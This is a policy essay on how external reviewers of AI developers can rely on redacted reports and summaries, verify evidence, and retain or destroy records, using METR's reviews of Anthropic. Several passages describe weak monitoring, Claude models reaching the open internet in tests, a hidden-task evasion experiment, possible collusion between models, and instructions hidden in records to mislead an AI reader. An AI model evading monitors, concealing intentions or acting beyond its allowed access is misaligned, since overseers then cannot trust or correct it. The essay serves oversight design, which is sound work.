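If only a few cleared reviewers read the hazardous details, everyone else who votes on a release has to rely on a summary. A developer worried about its trade secrets might want the same arrangement for the whole review. A good summary leaves out the secrets and keeps the facts the decision depends on. But if a summary omits a failure that would have stopped the release, people who read only the summary can't tell.

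Three different practices involve summaries or redaction, which means removing marked passages from a document before a wider audience sees it.

| Practice | Who reads the raw material | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted publication | The reviewer, while the public gets a version with cuts | The public has to trust the reviewer |
| Developer's summary | Only the developer | Nobody outside can see what the summary omits |
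| Trusted reader | A person or AI system that both sides accept, who reports to the reviewer | The reader may miss something or be misled |

Redacting a published report keeps secrets from the public and competitors, but the reviewer still sees them. If a developer objects to that, it can provide a summary instead, or a trusted reader can examine the material. Both options give the reviewer weaker evidence for the decision.

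### How METR judged Anthropic's redactions

METR has reviewed several reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) dealt with the danger that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later disaster. METR read the report both with and without the cuts, and judged the cuts on four criteria:

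- scope, meaning how much Anthropic removed and what kind of information it was
- justification, meaning whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave in public
- balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency
- materiality, meaning whether the missing text bore on any of METR's disagreements with the report

The cuts were fairly small. They covered how Anthropic filters its training data and trains its models, how the models differ from one generation to the next, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic said it made the cuts to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. It marked each cut where it occurred, and METR confirmed this, so readers had some assurance that the rest was intact. METR concluded that the redactions were justified on balance.

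Some of the missing text was material, because part of the argument depended on how much more effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) Anthropic had used to train Opus 4, and on how Opus 4.1 differed from it. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise what it had removed. The published report then disclosed that METR had received an estimate of the increase, without giving the figure. METR agreed with keeping the figure private, though it could not directly verify the figure. A developer can therefore have good reason to withhold even material evidence from the public, as long as the reviewer gets it.

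METR's March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* applied the same criteria to a report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had removed five passages, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR accepted the reasons with small reservations. One of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and METR would have added "operational security" to the label on the public safety passage. It thought that publishing any of the five would have done Anthropic some harm without adding much to public understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm. None of the five much affected METR's conclusions.

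METR also asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and some of the private answers changed METR's opinion. For instance, Anthropic's report described an experiment that tested whether the model could carry out a hidden task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model's ability and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained errors nobody had caught.

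METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have included each of these answers in its report. The four criteria apply to passages cut from a document, not to facts it never contained. Such omissions are harder to notice than a blacked-out paragraph, which a reader can see and ask about. To cover them, a binding scheme could require the reviewer to say whether it learned anything material that is missing even from the unredacted report.

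### When the cuts remove the best evidence

The redactions in METR's first two reviews hid little that would have changed a reader's mind. Two later reviews had a different result.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used the internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 report to write *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Someone who read only the public version might reach the same verdict while trusting the monitoring too much. That mistake would be more dangerous with a more capable model, because the verdict would then depend on the monitoring.

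Even this review relied on a summary, since Jurkovic and colleagues saw the whole internal report but none of the records behind it. They knew about the withheld examples only because Anthropic's staff had written them up.

The following month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. METR had much deeper access this time. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

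The reason is plausible, since a rival would want a record of which research methods sped up progress. But the public has to rely on METR's word for the result more than METR thinks is ideal. METR reduced the problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

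Anthropic's August report shows how a summary can mislead without containing a false statement. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97. A reviewer who had to act once the figure passed two would want to know that it might already have passed it. On a related question, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

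METR could warn readers about the missing evidence because its terms let it disclose whether Anthropic had made cuts and whether any finding depended significantly on them. METR had made a similar statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. There, METR said that, except where noted, the companies had held back nothing important to the conclusions. A law on binding review should give every reviewer the right to make such statements, because without them the public cannot tell whether the cuts matter to the findings.

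The law should also take the final decision about redactions away from the developer. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment on its own authority and to veto publication of the March and October reviews, though it did not use the veto. In March, METR reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model, and Anthropic made no redactions to the October review. But METR acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions, as Bot Mutiny reports. A reviewer with a legal right of access would be under less pressure, particularly if the neutral person who settles other secrecy disputes also ruled on redactions.

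### Mistakes in developers' own accounts

A developer's summary can be wrong even when nobody means to deceive. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers a February 2026 report, found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone.

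The Opus 4.6 report also relied on a survey of 16 staff. In the final results, none of them thought that the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Those results don't show that three had first said this was likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them, but could not tell how much without a fuller description of it.

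The most serious known omission concerned the cybersecurity tests in which Claude models reached the open internet. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July 2026 after scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed the models could have had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company wanted to disclose quickly and relied on an AI agent to find the transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. Staff found the set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

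Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts. Software searched them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, for Claude to review. The scan found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

Anthropic, not METR, discovered the missing transcripts, because it had to gather the records for outside review. If METR had accepted a summary of the three known incidents, Anthropic would have had less reason to look again. A duty to hand over raw material can therefore improve the developer's own knowledge, even if the reviewer reads only a fraction of it.

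### A procedure for relying on a summary

A reviewer can often use a summary safely if it has the means to check it. The following procedure keeps most raw material out of the reviewer's hands:

1. The developer lists every record that bears on the claim, including failed and abandoned tests, and freezes the list.
2. The reviewer draws a random sample from the list and reads those records in full on the developer's systems.
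3. A senior employee signs a statement on points that the records cannot show, with penalties for a false answer.
4. The reviewer interviews staff who did the work.
5. If anything contradicts the summary on a material point, the reviewer gets the raw records behind that claim.

The procedure depends most on having a complete list, because a reviewer who samples from an incomplete one learns nothing about the records left off it. Anthropic's missing transcripts appear to have been outside the 141,000 it scanned. If so, no sample from that set, however large, would have included the fourth incident.

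Financial auditors test whether a ledger is complete by starting from something outside it, such as a delivery note, and checking that the matching entry is there. Someone reviewing an AI developer could check its list of tests the same way, by starting from computing bills, invoices from testing firms, or tests named in staff messages, and confirming that each test is on the list. The developer could also give the reviewer a hash of the list before the sample is drawn, so that the reviewer would notice if the developer later removed an awkward record.

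METR has tried a milder version of signed statements. In 2025 it gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability. METR also asked that Anthropic's employees be able to read the answers, since a false answer is riskier to give when colleagues can see it.

In one answer, Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalised in training for voicing bad intentions may learn to stop voicing them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. In the signed statement, the company should therefore explain how it knows each fact, and the reviewer should ask for the evidence behind a few of the answers.

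Interviews can expose a false statement if the reviewer chooses whom to talk to. In 2025 Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system, and METR could privately contact both the volunteers and other employees who had not seen the company's answers. By the time it published, METR had managed to interview only one person. That person's account was broadly consistent with the checklist, but one interview can't establish much. A binding scheme could give the reviewer a staff list, let it choose whom to interview, and protect anyone who contradicts the company.

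The final step gives the developer a reason to write an accurate summary. The developer would lose little by presenting its evidence too favourably if a contradiction led only to a correction. Because a contradiction instead gives reviewers access to the underlying records, the developer does better to disclose the problem itself. An immaterial error, such as a wrong date, should not give reviewers that access, or they would have an incentive to search for trivial mistakes.

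### How much a random sample can catch

Suppose a share *p* of the records contradict the summary, and the reviewer reads *n* records drawn at random from a large collection. The chance that at least one of those *n* records contradicts the summary is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, a sample of 300 records has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one contradiction.

| Share of records that contradict the summary | Chance that 300 records include one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
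|---|---|---|
| 5% | Over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 |

At ten minutes a record, one person would need 50 hours to read 300 records. Reading 3,000 would take 500 hours, or about three people working full time throughout a 20-business-day review. Random sampling is impractical for finding rare events. If ten of 141,000 transcripts showed a model breaking into a real system, a random sample of 300 would have only about a 2% chance of including at least one of them. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to read roughly 36,500 transcripts, about a quarter of the collection.

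These figures also hold only if the reviewer recognises every contradictory record it reads. If it noticed only half of them, the 95% in the table would fall to 78%.

A reviewer can do much better by sampling most heavily where contradictions are likely. Suppose that 0.1% of all records contradict the summary, and that all of them are in the incident files, which make up 5% of the collection. Then 2% of the incident files contradict the summary, and a random sample of 150 incident files has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The reviewer can draw the other 150 records from the rest of the collection, in case the contradictions are there instead.

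If a reviewer checks 300 random records and none contradicts the summary, the reviewer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the records do. That is good support for a claim about what usually happens, such as "staff review most alerts within a day", but poor support for a claim that something never happened. A developer that says none of its models reached the internet is wrong if even one did, and a 1% error rate among 141,000 transcripts would mean 1,410 exceptions.

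### AI systems as readers

An AI system can read all of the records, which makes it useful for finding rare events. In the earlier example of ten bad transcripts among 141,000, an AI reader with a 50% chance of spotting each one would find at least one of the ten 99.9% of the time if its misses were independent. They probably would not be, because a reader that misses one bad transcript is likely to miss others like it. If it recognised either all ten or none, the chance would be only 50%, which is still far better than the 2% chance for a human reading a sample of 300.

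False alarms also take time to check. If the AI reader wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless transcripts, a person would have to review about 1,400 of them.

Anthropic already uses AI to review large collections of material. It had an AI system scan the tasks used to train Opus 4.6 for any that might reward a model for seeking power, but the scan failed to run on 4% of them. METR learned this only in private correspondence. Anthropic's staff then did a basic check that the unscanned tasks looked no more worrying than the rest, which removed much of METR's doubt. METR also thought the AI system should be asked more explicitly what each task rewarded. A reader told only that "an AI scan found little cause for concern" would not have learned of either problem. Anyone who relies on an AI-made summary needs to know how many records the system failed to read and exactly what it was asked to look for.

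A developer's own model may also be an unreliable check on the developer's evidence. In one section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from misaligned Claude models. This may catch errors in the argument, but if the assessment is wrong about Claude, Claude's review is unreliable for the same reason. METR recommends using several different models for important reviews, ideally with people checking their judgements, to lower the risk that a single system misses something or that models collude.

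A binding reviewer could instead run an open model, one whose weights are public, inside a secure enclave on the developer's systems. The model would read the developer's records and answer the reviewer's questions about them. No one outside the company would see the records, and the model would retain nothing afterwards. A developer might accept this arrangement for material it would refuse to show a human reviewer, such as a full training recipe.

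Because the model is public, the developer could download a copy, test its documents on it and reword them until the answers were favourable. It could also hide instructions in the records, telling the model to ignore a file or call a result harmless. Choosing the model at random from a list after the developer has frozen its records makes both tricks harder, and so does keeping the questions secret until the reading begins. Neither precaution fully prevents them, because wording that misleads one model often misleads others.

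Even if the developer is honest, the records may mislead the reader, because many of them are transcripts written by the model under review. In a related point about Anthropic's monitoring, METR says that a message that can trigger bad behaviour in one copy of a model might also work on the copy monitoring it. An open model from another company is less likely to react the same way, but if the model under review is capable and recognises that its reader is automated, it could still write with that reader in mind.

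The reviewer can measure ordinary errors by planting test records. If it adds 100 invented transcripts that contain a known problem and the AI reader finds 90, the AI reader probably misses at least a tenth of similar real problems, since real cases may be harder to spot. A person should also read some of the records the AI reader did not flag, because reading only the flagged ones would reveal false alarms but not misses.

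An AI reader in the enclave could put a trade secret into its summary if it can write freely. The reviewer can prevent most such leaks by limiting it to fixed answers, such as "consistent", "contradicts" or "unclear", each with a record number. Those answers contain too little detail to justify blocking a product, and a developer would rightly object to a veto based on a language model's unexplained opinion. The AI reader is better suited to flagging records for people to check. A reviewer or a neutral expert can then read those records on the developer's premises and give their own reasons.

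### Which decisions can rest on a summary

A summary is more trustworthy when it counts against the company that wrote it. If a developer reports that its model gives substantial help with biological weapons, the reviewer can accept this without reading the dangerous answers, because the developer gains nothing by inventing it. A report that the model gives no such help needs checking. A reviewer can therefore often veto a release based on a summary, but normally needs some raw evidence to approve one.

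For the model in the biological weapons example, the division might look like this:

| Claim by the developer | What the reviewer can rely on | When it needs the raw records |
|---|---|---|
| The training data excluded certain virology papers | A signed statement and a list of excluded topics | If the model shows knowledge it should not have |
| Staff normally follow the release checklist | A summary and a random sample of past releases | If the sample contradicts it on a material point |
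| The model can give substantial help | The developer's admission | Only to judge which safeguards are needed |
| The safeguards stopped every serious attempt in testing | An AI search of all the transcripts, with human checks | Always for the flagged transcripts and a sample of the rest |
| The model falls below a numerical threshold | A summary that gives the full range of estimates | If the range includes the threshold |

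How far a reviewer can rely on a summary also depends on the size of the decision. For a minor update to a model the reviewer has already examined, a summary with a signed list of changes and a small sample may be enough, because most of the evidence from the earlier review still applies. A new model with a large jump in ability has no such evidence to draw on. METR took little assurance about Opus 4.6 from the good behaviour of Opus 4.5, because private information about the changes in scale and training, along with METR's own tests, suggested that the two models might differ significantly. A reviewer who had only Anthropic's published assurance that the models were similar would have had less reason to doubt it.

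## Limiting what reviewers keep without losing the grounds for a decision

A reviewer that checks a developer's summary against raw records ends the review with copies, notes and test results. Destroying all of them on the last day would be safest for the developer, because they could no longer be stolen from the reviewer. But the reviewer would then lack the records it needs to defend a veto if the developer challenges it in court, to show an auditor that it did its work properly, or to explain to investigators after an accident why it approved the model.

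The conflict between limiting what reviewers keep and preserving the grounds for a decision is smaller than it seems, because someone else can hold the record. The designer of a review process can decide separately, for each kind of material, who keeps it and for how long.

### Who can hold the evidence

| Arrangement | What an intruder could take from the reviewer | Main weakness of the record |
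|---|---|---|
| Reviewer never copies it | Nothing | The developer may later change or delete the original |
| Reviewer deletes it after use | Nothing, once the deletion is complete | Nobody can check the reviewer's reading of it unless someone can recreate it |
| Developer keeps it under seal | Nothing | The developer has a motive to lose evidence against itself |
| Neutral custodian keeps it | Nothing, but the custodian becomes a target | Another organisation has to stay secure for years |
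| Reviewer keeps it | Everything it kept | The reviewer might lose or alter it |

Keeping something under seal means the developer sets aside an exact copy and may not open, change or delete it without permission. This suits model weights. The reviewer can test the model without a copy, but a court that wanted to repeat a test would need the same version. Charnock and colleagues similarly argue that replication requires access to a model even after the developer has replaced it. The developer should also preserve the filters, the system prompt and the software that ran the model. A sealed copy of a dangerous model is worth stealing, so it should be kept offline.

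Reviewers can delete the activations they record from a model almost immediately. At 2 megabytes per token, the figure used earlier for a large model, 10,000 prompts of 500 tokens would produce 10 terabytes of activations, ten times the size of the model itself. Reviewers can keep their analysis program, settings and results instead, and anyone with the sealed weights can regenerate the activations. The regenerated values may differ slightly on other hardware, so the record should state how close a match counts as confirmation.

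Transcripts are harder to recreate, because models usually generate text partly at random and a prompt that worked once may fail the next time. They may also contain working bypasses and dangerous answers. If each reviewer kept its own transcripts, it would accumulate bypasses for every major model. It is better for a neutral custodian, such as a court's secure records office, to hold the transcripts, and it doesn't need to be able to read them. It can store them in an encrypted file while the developer, the reviewer and the court each hold one share of the key. Any two shares open the file, so the reviewer can't open it alone and the developer can't block access by destroying its share.

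Most internal documents can stay with the developer if the reviewer lists the ones it read. The custodian should keep copies of the few pages on which the reviewer based its decision, because the developer would gain most if those disappeared.

The reviewer can't give its notes to the developer, because they would reveal how the reviewer works and which employees criticised the company. The reviewer should move anything relevant to the decision into a final file and delete the rest. It should keep its final reasons permanently, with any hazardous details in a separate annex held by the custodian.

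### Proving which file the reviewer examined

A reviewer that leaves a document with the developer needs a way to show later whether the developer has produced the same one. It can use a cryptographic fingerprint, the kind of hash that enclaves use to identify software. A public formula such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. The procedure is short:

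1. The reviewer computes the fingerprint while it still has access to the file, using software it trusts.
2. Both sides sign and date a list of fingerprints, and the custodian gets a copy.
3. The reviewer gives up its access to the files.
4. In a dispute, the developer produces the file, and anyone allowed to see it can compute the fingerprint again and compare.

For a one-terabyte model, the reviewer keeps 32 bytes instead of 10¹².

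For a large collection, the reviewer can also pair up the fingerprints, compute a fingerprint of each pair, and repeat until only one is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree. Someone who holds a transcript can later prove that it belonged to a collection of 141,000 by showing it with at most 18 fingerprints, since 2¹⁸ is more than 141,000. Those fingerprints take up less than 600 bytes and don't reveal any other transcript.

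A fingerprint can give away a very short secret. If a file contains only a four-digit number, an attacker can compute the fingerprints of all 10,000 possibilities and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to the file before computing the fingerprint prevents this, as long as whoever holds the file keeps that number secret too.

A fingerprint also can't restore a lost file. If the developer fails to produce a file it kept under seal, the court could draw an adverse inference. A matching fingerprint proves only that the file is unchanged, not that it was accurate when the developer wrote it.

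### What existing rules require

| Rule | Who keeps the record | What they keep | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| US standard for auditing public companies | Auditor | Papers behind the conclusion, including contrary evidence | Seven years |
| Rule for California's State Auditor | Public auditor | Papers behind a completed audit | At least three years after publication |
| EU AI Act | Public authorities and the experts they appoint | Only data that is strictly necessary | Until they no longer need it |
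| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Developer | Unredacted audit report and detailed test records | While the model is available, plus five years |

The US rules on company audits put the most weight on keeping evidence. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1215*, in the version that takes effect on 15 December 2026, an experienced auditor with no connection to the job must be able to tell from the papers what the team did, found and concluded. The team must assemble its final file within 14 days of releasing its report. After that, it can add material labelled with a date, a name and a reason, but it can't delete any. In *18 U.S.C. § 1520*, Congress required audit papers to be kept for at least five years, and the SEC's *Retention of Records Relevant to Audits and Reviews* raised the minimum to seven. The California rule, as published by FindLaw, shows that a public auditor can work with a shorter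 minimum.

A company's auditors don't have to copy everything they inspect. When they sample invoices, they can record, for example, that they started at invoice 452 and took every 40th one. For significant contracts, they need copies or extracts. A reviewer of an AI model could similarly record which transcripts it took from a frozen list and ask the custodian to hold only the most important ones.

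The EU AI Act's *Article 78* requires authorities to delete data as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, applies this duty to outside experts who evaluate models for the European Commission. The experts must also keep sensitive information available to the Commission. They can satisfy both duties by handing over their records and then deleting their own copies.

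It is less clear when the Commission itself stops needing the evidence. It has five years from the end of a violation to impose a fine, but each step in an investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court. It can also reopen a case that it closed on the basis of misleading information, and without the original evidence it would struggle to show that the developer had misled it. A duty to delete what is "no longer needed" could therefore allow the Commission to keep developers' secrets for a decade. A fixed retention period, which the Commission could extend for a pending case, would give developers more certainty.

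The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and keep the full audit report, along with test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody has tried these provisions. The bill would have tied the retention period to the time a model is available. That makes sense for an approved model, which could cause an accident years after its release, but a blocked model never becomes available, so the period might never start. The US auditing standard avoids this gap by starting its seven-year period at the end of the auditors' main work when they issue no report.

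### Hearing an appeal without exposing the evidence

A court judging a veto needs the record as it stood when the reviewer decided. In the US, under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), a court can uphold a federal agency's decision only on the grounds the agency relied on at the time. A government reviewer therefore couldn't block a release for a vague reason and then give a better one after the developer sued.

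Much of the secret evidence in such an appeal would be the developer's own. The developer can therefore still argue its whole case if the judge closes the courtroom, seals the evidence and publishes a redacted judgment. Secrecy is a bigger problem when the reviewer relies on something the developer has not seen, such as unpublished test questions, a competitor's records or classified information.

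The EU regulation addresses this problem in proceedings that could lead to a fine. The developer receives the documents behind the Commission's preliminary findings, with other parties' secrets redacted, and has at least 21 days to respond. A limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the whole file unredacted, but can't tell the developer what it contains. The Commission can require them to read some of it on its premises. These outside advisers have a week to request a version of a document that the developer can see. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from them. In its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026), CCIA Europe, a trade association of technology companies, had asked for stronger rights of defence than the draft offered.

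Outside experts can check a calculation or a test method, but they may not know the model as well as the engineers who built it. If a finding depends on an unusual feature of the model, the engineers best able to rebut it may never see it. Classified evidence makes this problem worse. In some British cases, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the secret evidence and argues against it, but normally can't discuss it with the party whose interests they represent.

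US courts have set a minimum for the evidence the government must show a company. In 2012, President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy site. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that Ralls had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or have it banned, without relying on the classified evidence the government had filed. A reviewer's veto is likewise more likely to survive a legal challenge if the reviewer can defend it with evidence the developer has seen.

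### Ending a reviewer's access

Every account the reviewer used should expire automatically on the last day of the review, and an extension should need fresh approval for each person. Hurel and colleagues also recommend termination checklists and searches for dormant accounts, with the developer and evaluator jointly responsible for both. A checklist should cover API keys, shared folders and building passes as well as logins.

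Limits on what reviewers keep should also cover any version of the model that a reviewer fine-tuned. A reviewer looking for hidden abilities may have trained a copy to answer dangerous questions, and that copy could still be running on the developer's servers after the reviewer has gone. The developer should either seal the copy as evidence or delete it. If the copy is deleted, the reviewer should keep a record of its training examples and settings so that someone could recreate it.

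The reviewer then returns or destroys whatever else it holds. A named senior person signs a certificate that lists each item, how the reviewer destroyed it and when the last backup will expire. The expiry date matters because a firm that keeps backups for 90 days may still have a copy of a transcript for that long after deleting it. The certificate makes someone answerable for a false statement and gives an investigator a list to check, though it doesn't prove that no other copy exists.

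Access logs help trace a leak, but they can expose a reviewer's methods to the developer. The EU regulation lets the Commission require a developer to switch off logging of the Commission's access, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation. This hides the test questions from the developer, but it could remove the only independent record of what a reviewer's account did. The system could instead encrypt the log and send it to the custodian, who would open it only if someone suspected a breach.

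None of these steps affects what people remember. Under the EU regulation, an outside lawyer or expert who has seen the secret file must report taking a job with the developer or a competitor during the investigation or in the three years after it. They must also assure the Commission that they no longer have access to the documents. The Commission has to rely on their promise not to disclose or use what they remember. A cooling-off period before taking such a job would add some protection.

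### When a login or a copy survives

A routine administrative mistake can lead to a security failure. Suppose a review runs two weeks over, and someone extends the whole team's accounts, including that of a contractor who has already left, but sets the new expiry date a year too late. Four months later, an intruder uses the contractor's password to query a version of the model without filters. The developer could have caught the mistake by listing every account from the review and trying to log in to each one after the end date.

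Undeclared copies are harder to find. A reviewer might paste a bypass into a message to a colleague, and the chat service might keep it long after the firm has certified that all copies are gone. Independent inspectors could search the reviewer's systems for such copies, though they would probably miss one on a personal phone.

SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report safety incidents, including the theft of a model's weights, to California's Attorney General. That is too long to wait when a reviewer's login is stolen, because the developer can close the account within minutes of finding out. A reviewer should warn the developer as soon as it suspects a breach, and send the regulator a fuller report within a few days. If a leaked bypass might work on other companies' models, those companies need a warning too. If the reviewer's test questions have leaked to the developer, the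 reviewer should tell the regulator first and replace the questions before it tests another model.

The Commission can end an expert's appointment for failing to protect secrets properly. SB 1047 would have allowed fines on auditors who broke its audit rules, up to $10 million in total for related violations. The heaviest penalties for security lapses should be for concealing them. If an evaluator loses its licence whenever it reports a missing laptop, its staff have a reason to delay reporting the loss in case the laptop is found.

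### What the public decision must state

Even if most of the evidence is secret, a reviewer can publish enough for outsiders to judge what kind of decision it made and to compare it with later events. A public decision should state:

- the model and version, with a fingerprint of the weights
- the result, any conditions and the legal test the reviewer applied
- the general type of danger and how confident the reviewer is
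- the access it had, and any it asked for but did not get
- whether secret evidence was essential to the result, and what kind of evidence it was
- what would make the reviewer reconsider
- any dissent, and how to appeal

For the model that might help with biological weapons, the notice could state that testers repeatedly got past the safeguards against biological misuse. It could add that they had an unfiltered version of the model and the internal test reports, but no permission to fine-tune. It could also state that the prompts are secret but essential to the finding, and that the reviewer will test a repaired filter if the developer submits one. An attacker who read the notice would learn that a weakness exists but not how to exploit it.

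An approval also needs limits, and Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. For example, an approval could lapse if the developer changed the weights or weakened a filter. Brundage and colleagues also want companies to have a chance to correct factual errors before publication without influencing the conclusions.

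A developer may object that a draft decision would reveal a secret. SB 1047 would have let the developer redact its audit report itself before publishing it, but only where reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or information that is confidential by law. The Attorney General could have asked for the unredacted version.

The EU regulation gives the Commission the final decision on whether to disclose information that a company claims is secret, in proceedings that could lead to a fine. The company may have to justify each claim and provide a description of each redaction that can be made public. If it doesn't, the Commission can treat the information as not confidential. Before disclosing information despite a claim, the Commission must give the company a week to object. If the company objects, the Commission must issue a reasoned decision and wait at least another week,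 during which the company can ask a court to intervene. The Commission can disclose even a genuine business secret if there is an overriding interest in disclosure.

This procedure is quick, but the Commission rules on objections in a case it is bringing. In a binding review, the neutral person who settles other secrecy disputes could rule on them instead. Hazardous details need a stricter rule, because publishing them could harm people outside the dispute. The neutral person should take advice from a cleared specialist, and a developer's consent should not be enough to release a working bypass. While objections are pending, the reviewer can publish the result on the day it decides and withhold only the disputed passages.

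### A retention schedule for a vetoed release

Suppose the reviewer in the biological weapons example finds a bypass and blocks the model. A hypothetical law gives the developer 60 days to appeal and sets a standard retention period of seven years. Nobody may delete relevant material during a lawsuit or investigation.

| Item | Holder | Period | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, filters and software | Developer, sealed and offline | Until the time for appeal has passed or the appeal ends, longer if the developer still uses the model | A court may want to repeat a test, and internal use could cause an accident |
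| Fingerprints of those files | Reviewer and custodian, with the weights' fingerprint published | Permanently | They show whether the developer later releases the same files |
| Activations | Nobody | Deleted when the test ends | Anyone with the sealed weights can recreate them |
| Test programs, settings and scores | Reviewer | Seven years | They show how the reviewer reached its findings |
| Prompts that got past the filter | Custodian, with a working copy for cleared reviewers | Seven years, but the working copy only until the reviewer has tested the repair | The reviewer needs them to check a new filter |
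| Dangerous answers | Custodian, encrypted | Until the time for appeal has passed or the appeal ends | They prove the danger, but later uses don't justify the risk |
| Transcripts of failed attempts | Custodian | Seven years | Without them, nobody can check how often the bypass worked |
| Internal test reports | Developer, sealed, with the decisive pages at the custodian | Seven years | The developer might lose the pages that count against it |
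| Training recipe | Developer only | No duty to keep it for the review | The reviewer never needed it |
| Interview notes | Reviewer, with names stored separately | Seven years | Staff who contradicted the company need protection |
| Drafts and rough notes | Reviewer | Deleted within 14 days of the decision, except for contrary evidence and dissents | They may contain secrets that played no part in the decision |
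| Access logs | Custodian, encrypted | Seven years | They help to trace a leak |
| Full reasons | Reviewer, with the hazardous annex at the custodian | Permanently, but seven years for the annex | A court or a later reviewer needs to know why |
| Public decision | Anyone | Permanently | It lets outsiders compare the decision with later events |

Deleting drafts after 14 days could create legal problems for a reviewer in the US, where anyone who expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant evidence. A reviewer that blocks a major product should expect to be sued. The law would have to specify which drafts the reviewer may discard, or the developer could accuse it of destroying evidence.

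If the reviewer had approved the model, most of the seven-year retention periods would need to start when the developer withdrew it from use, rather than on the day of the decision. Otherwise, if the model caused an accident in the eighth year after approval, investigators might have little more than the reviewer's reasons and a set of fingerprints.
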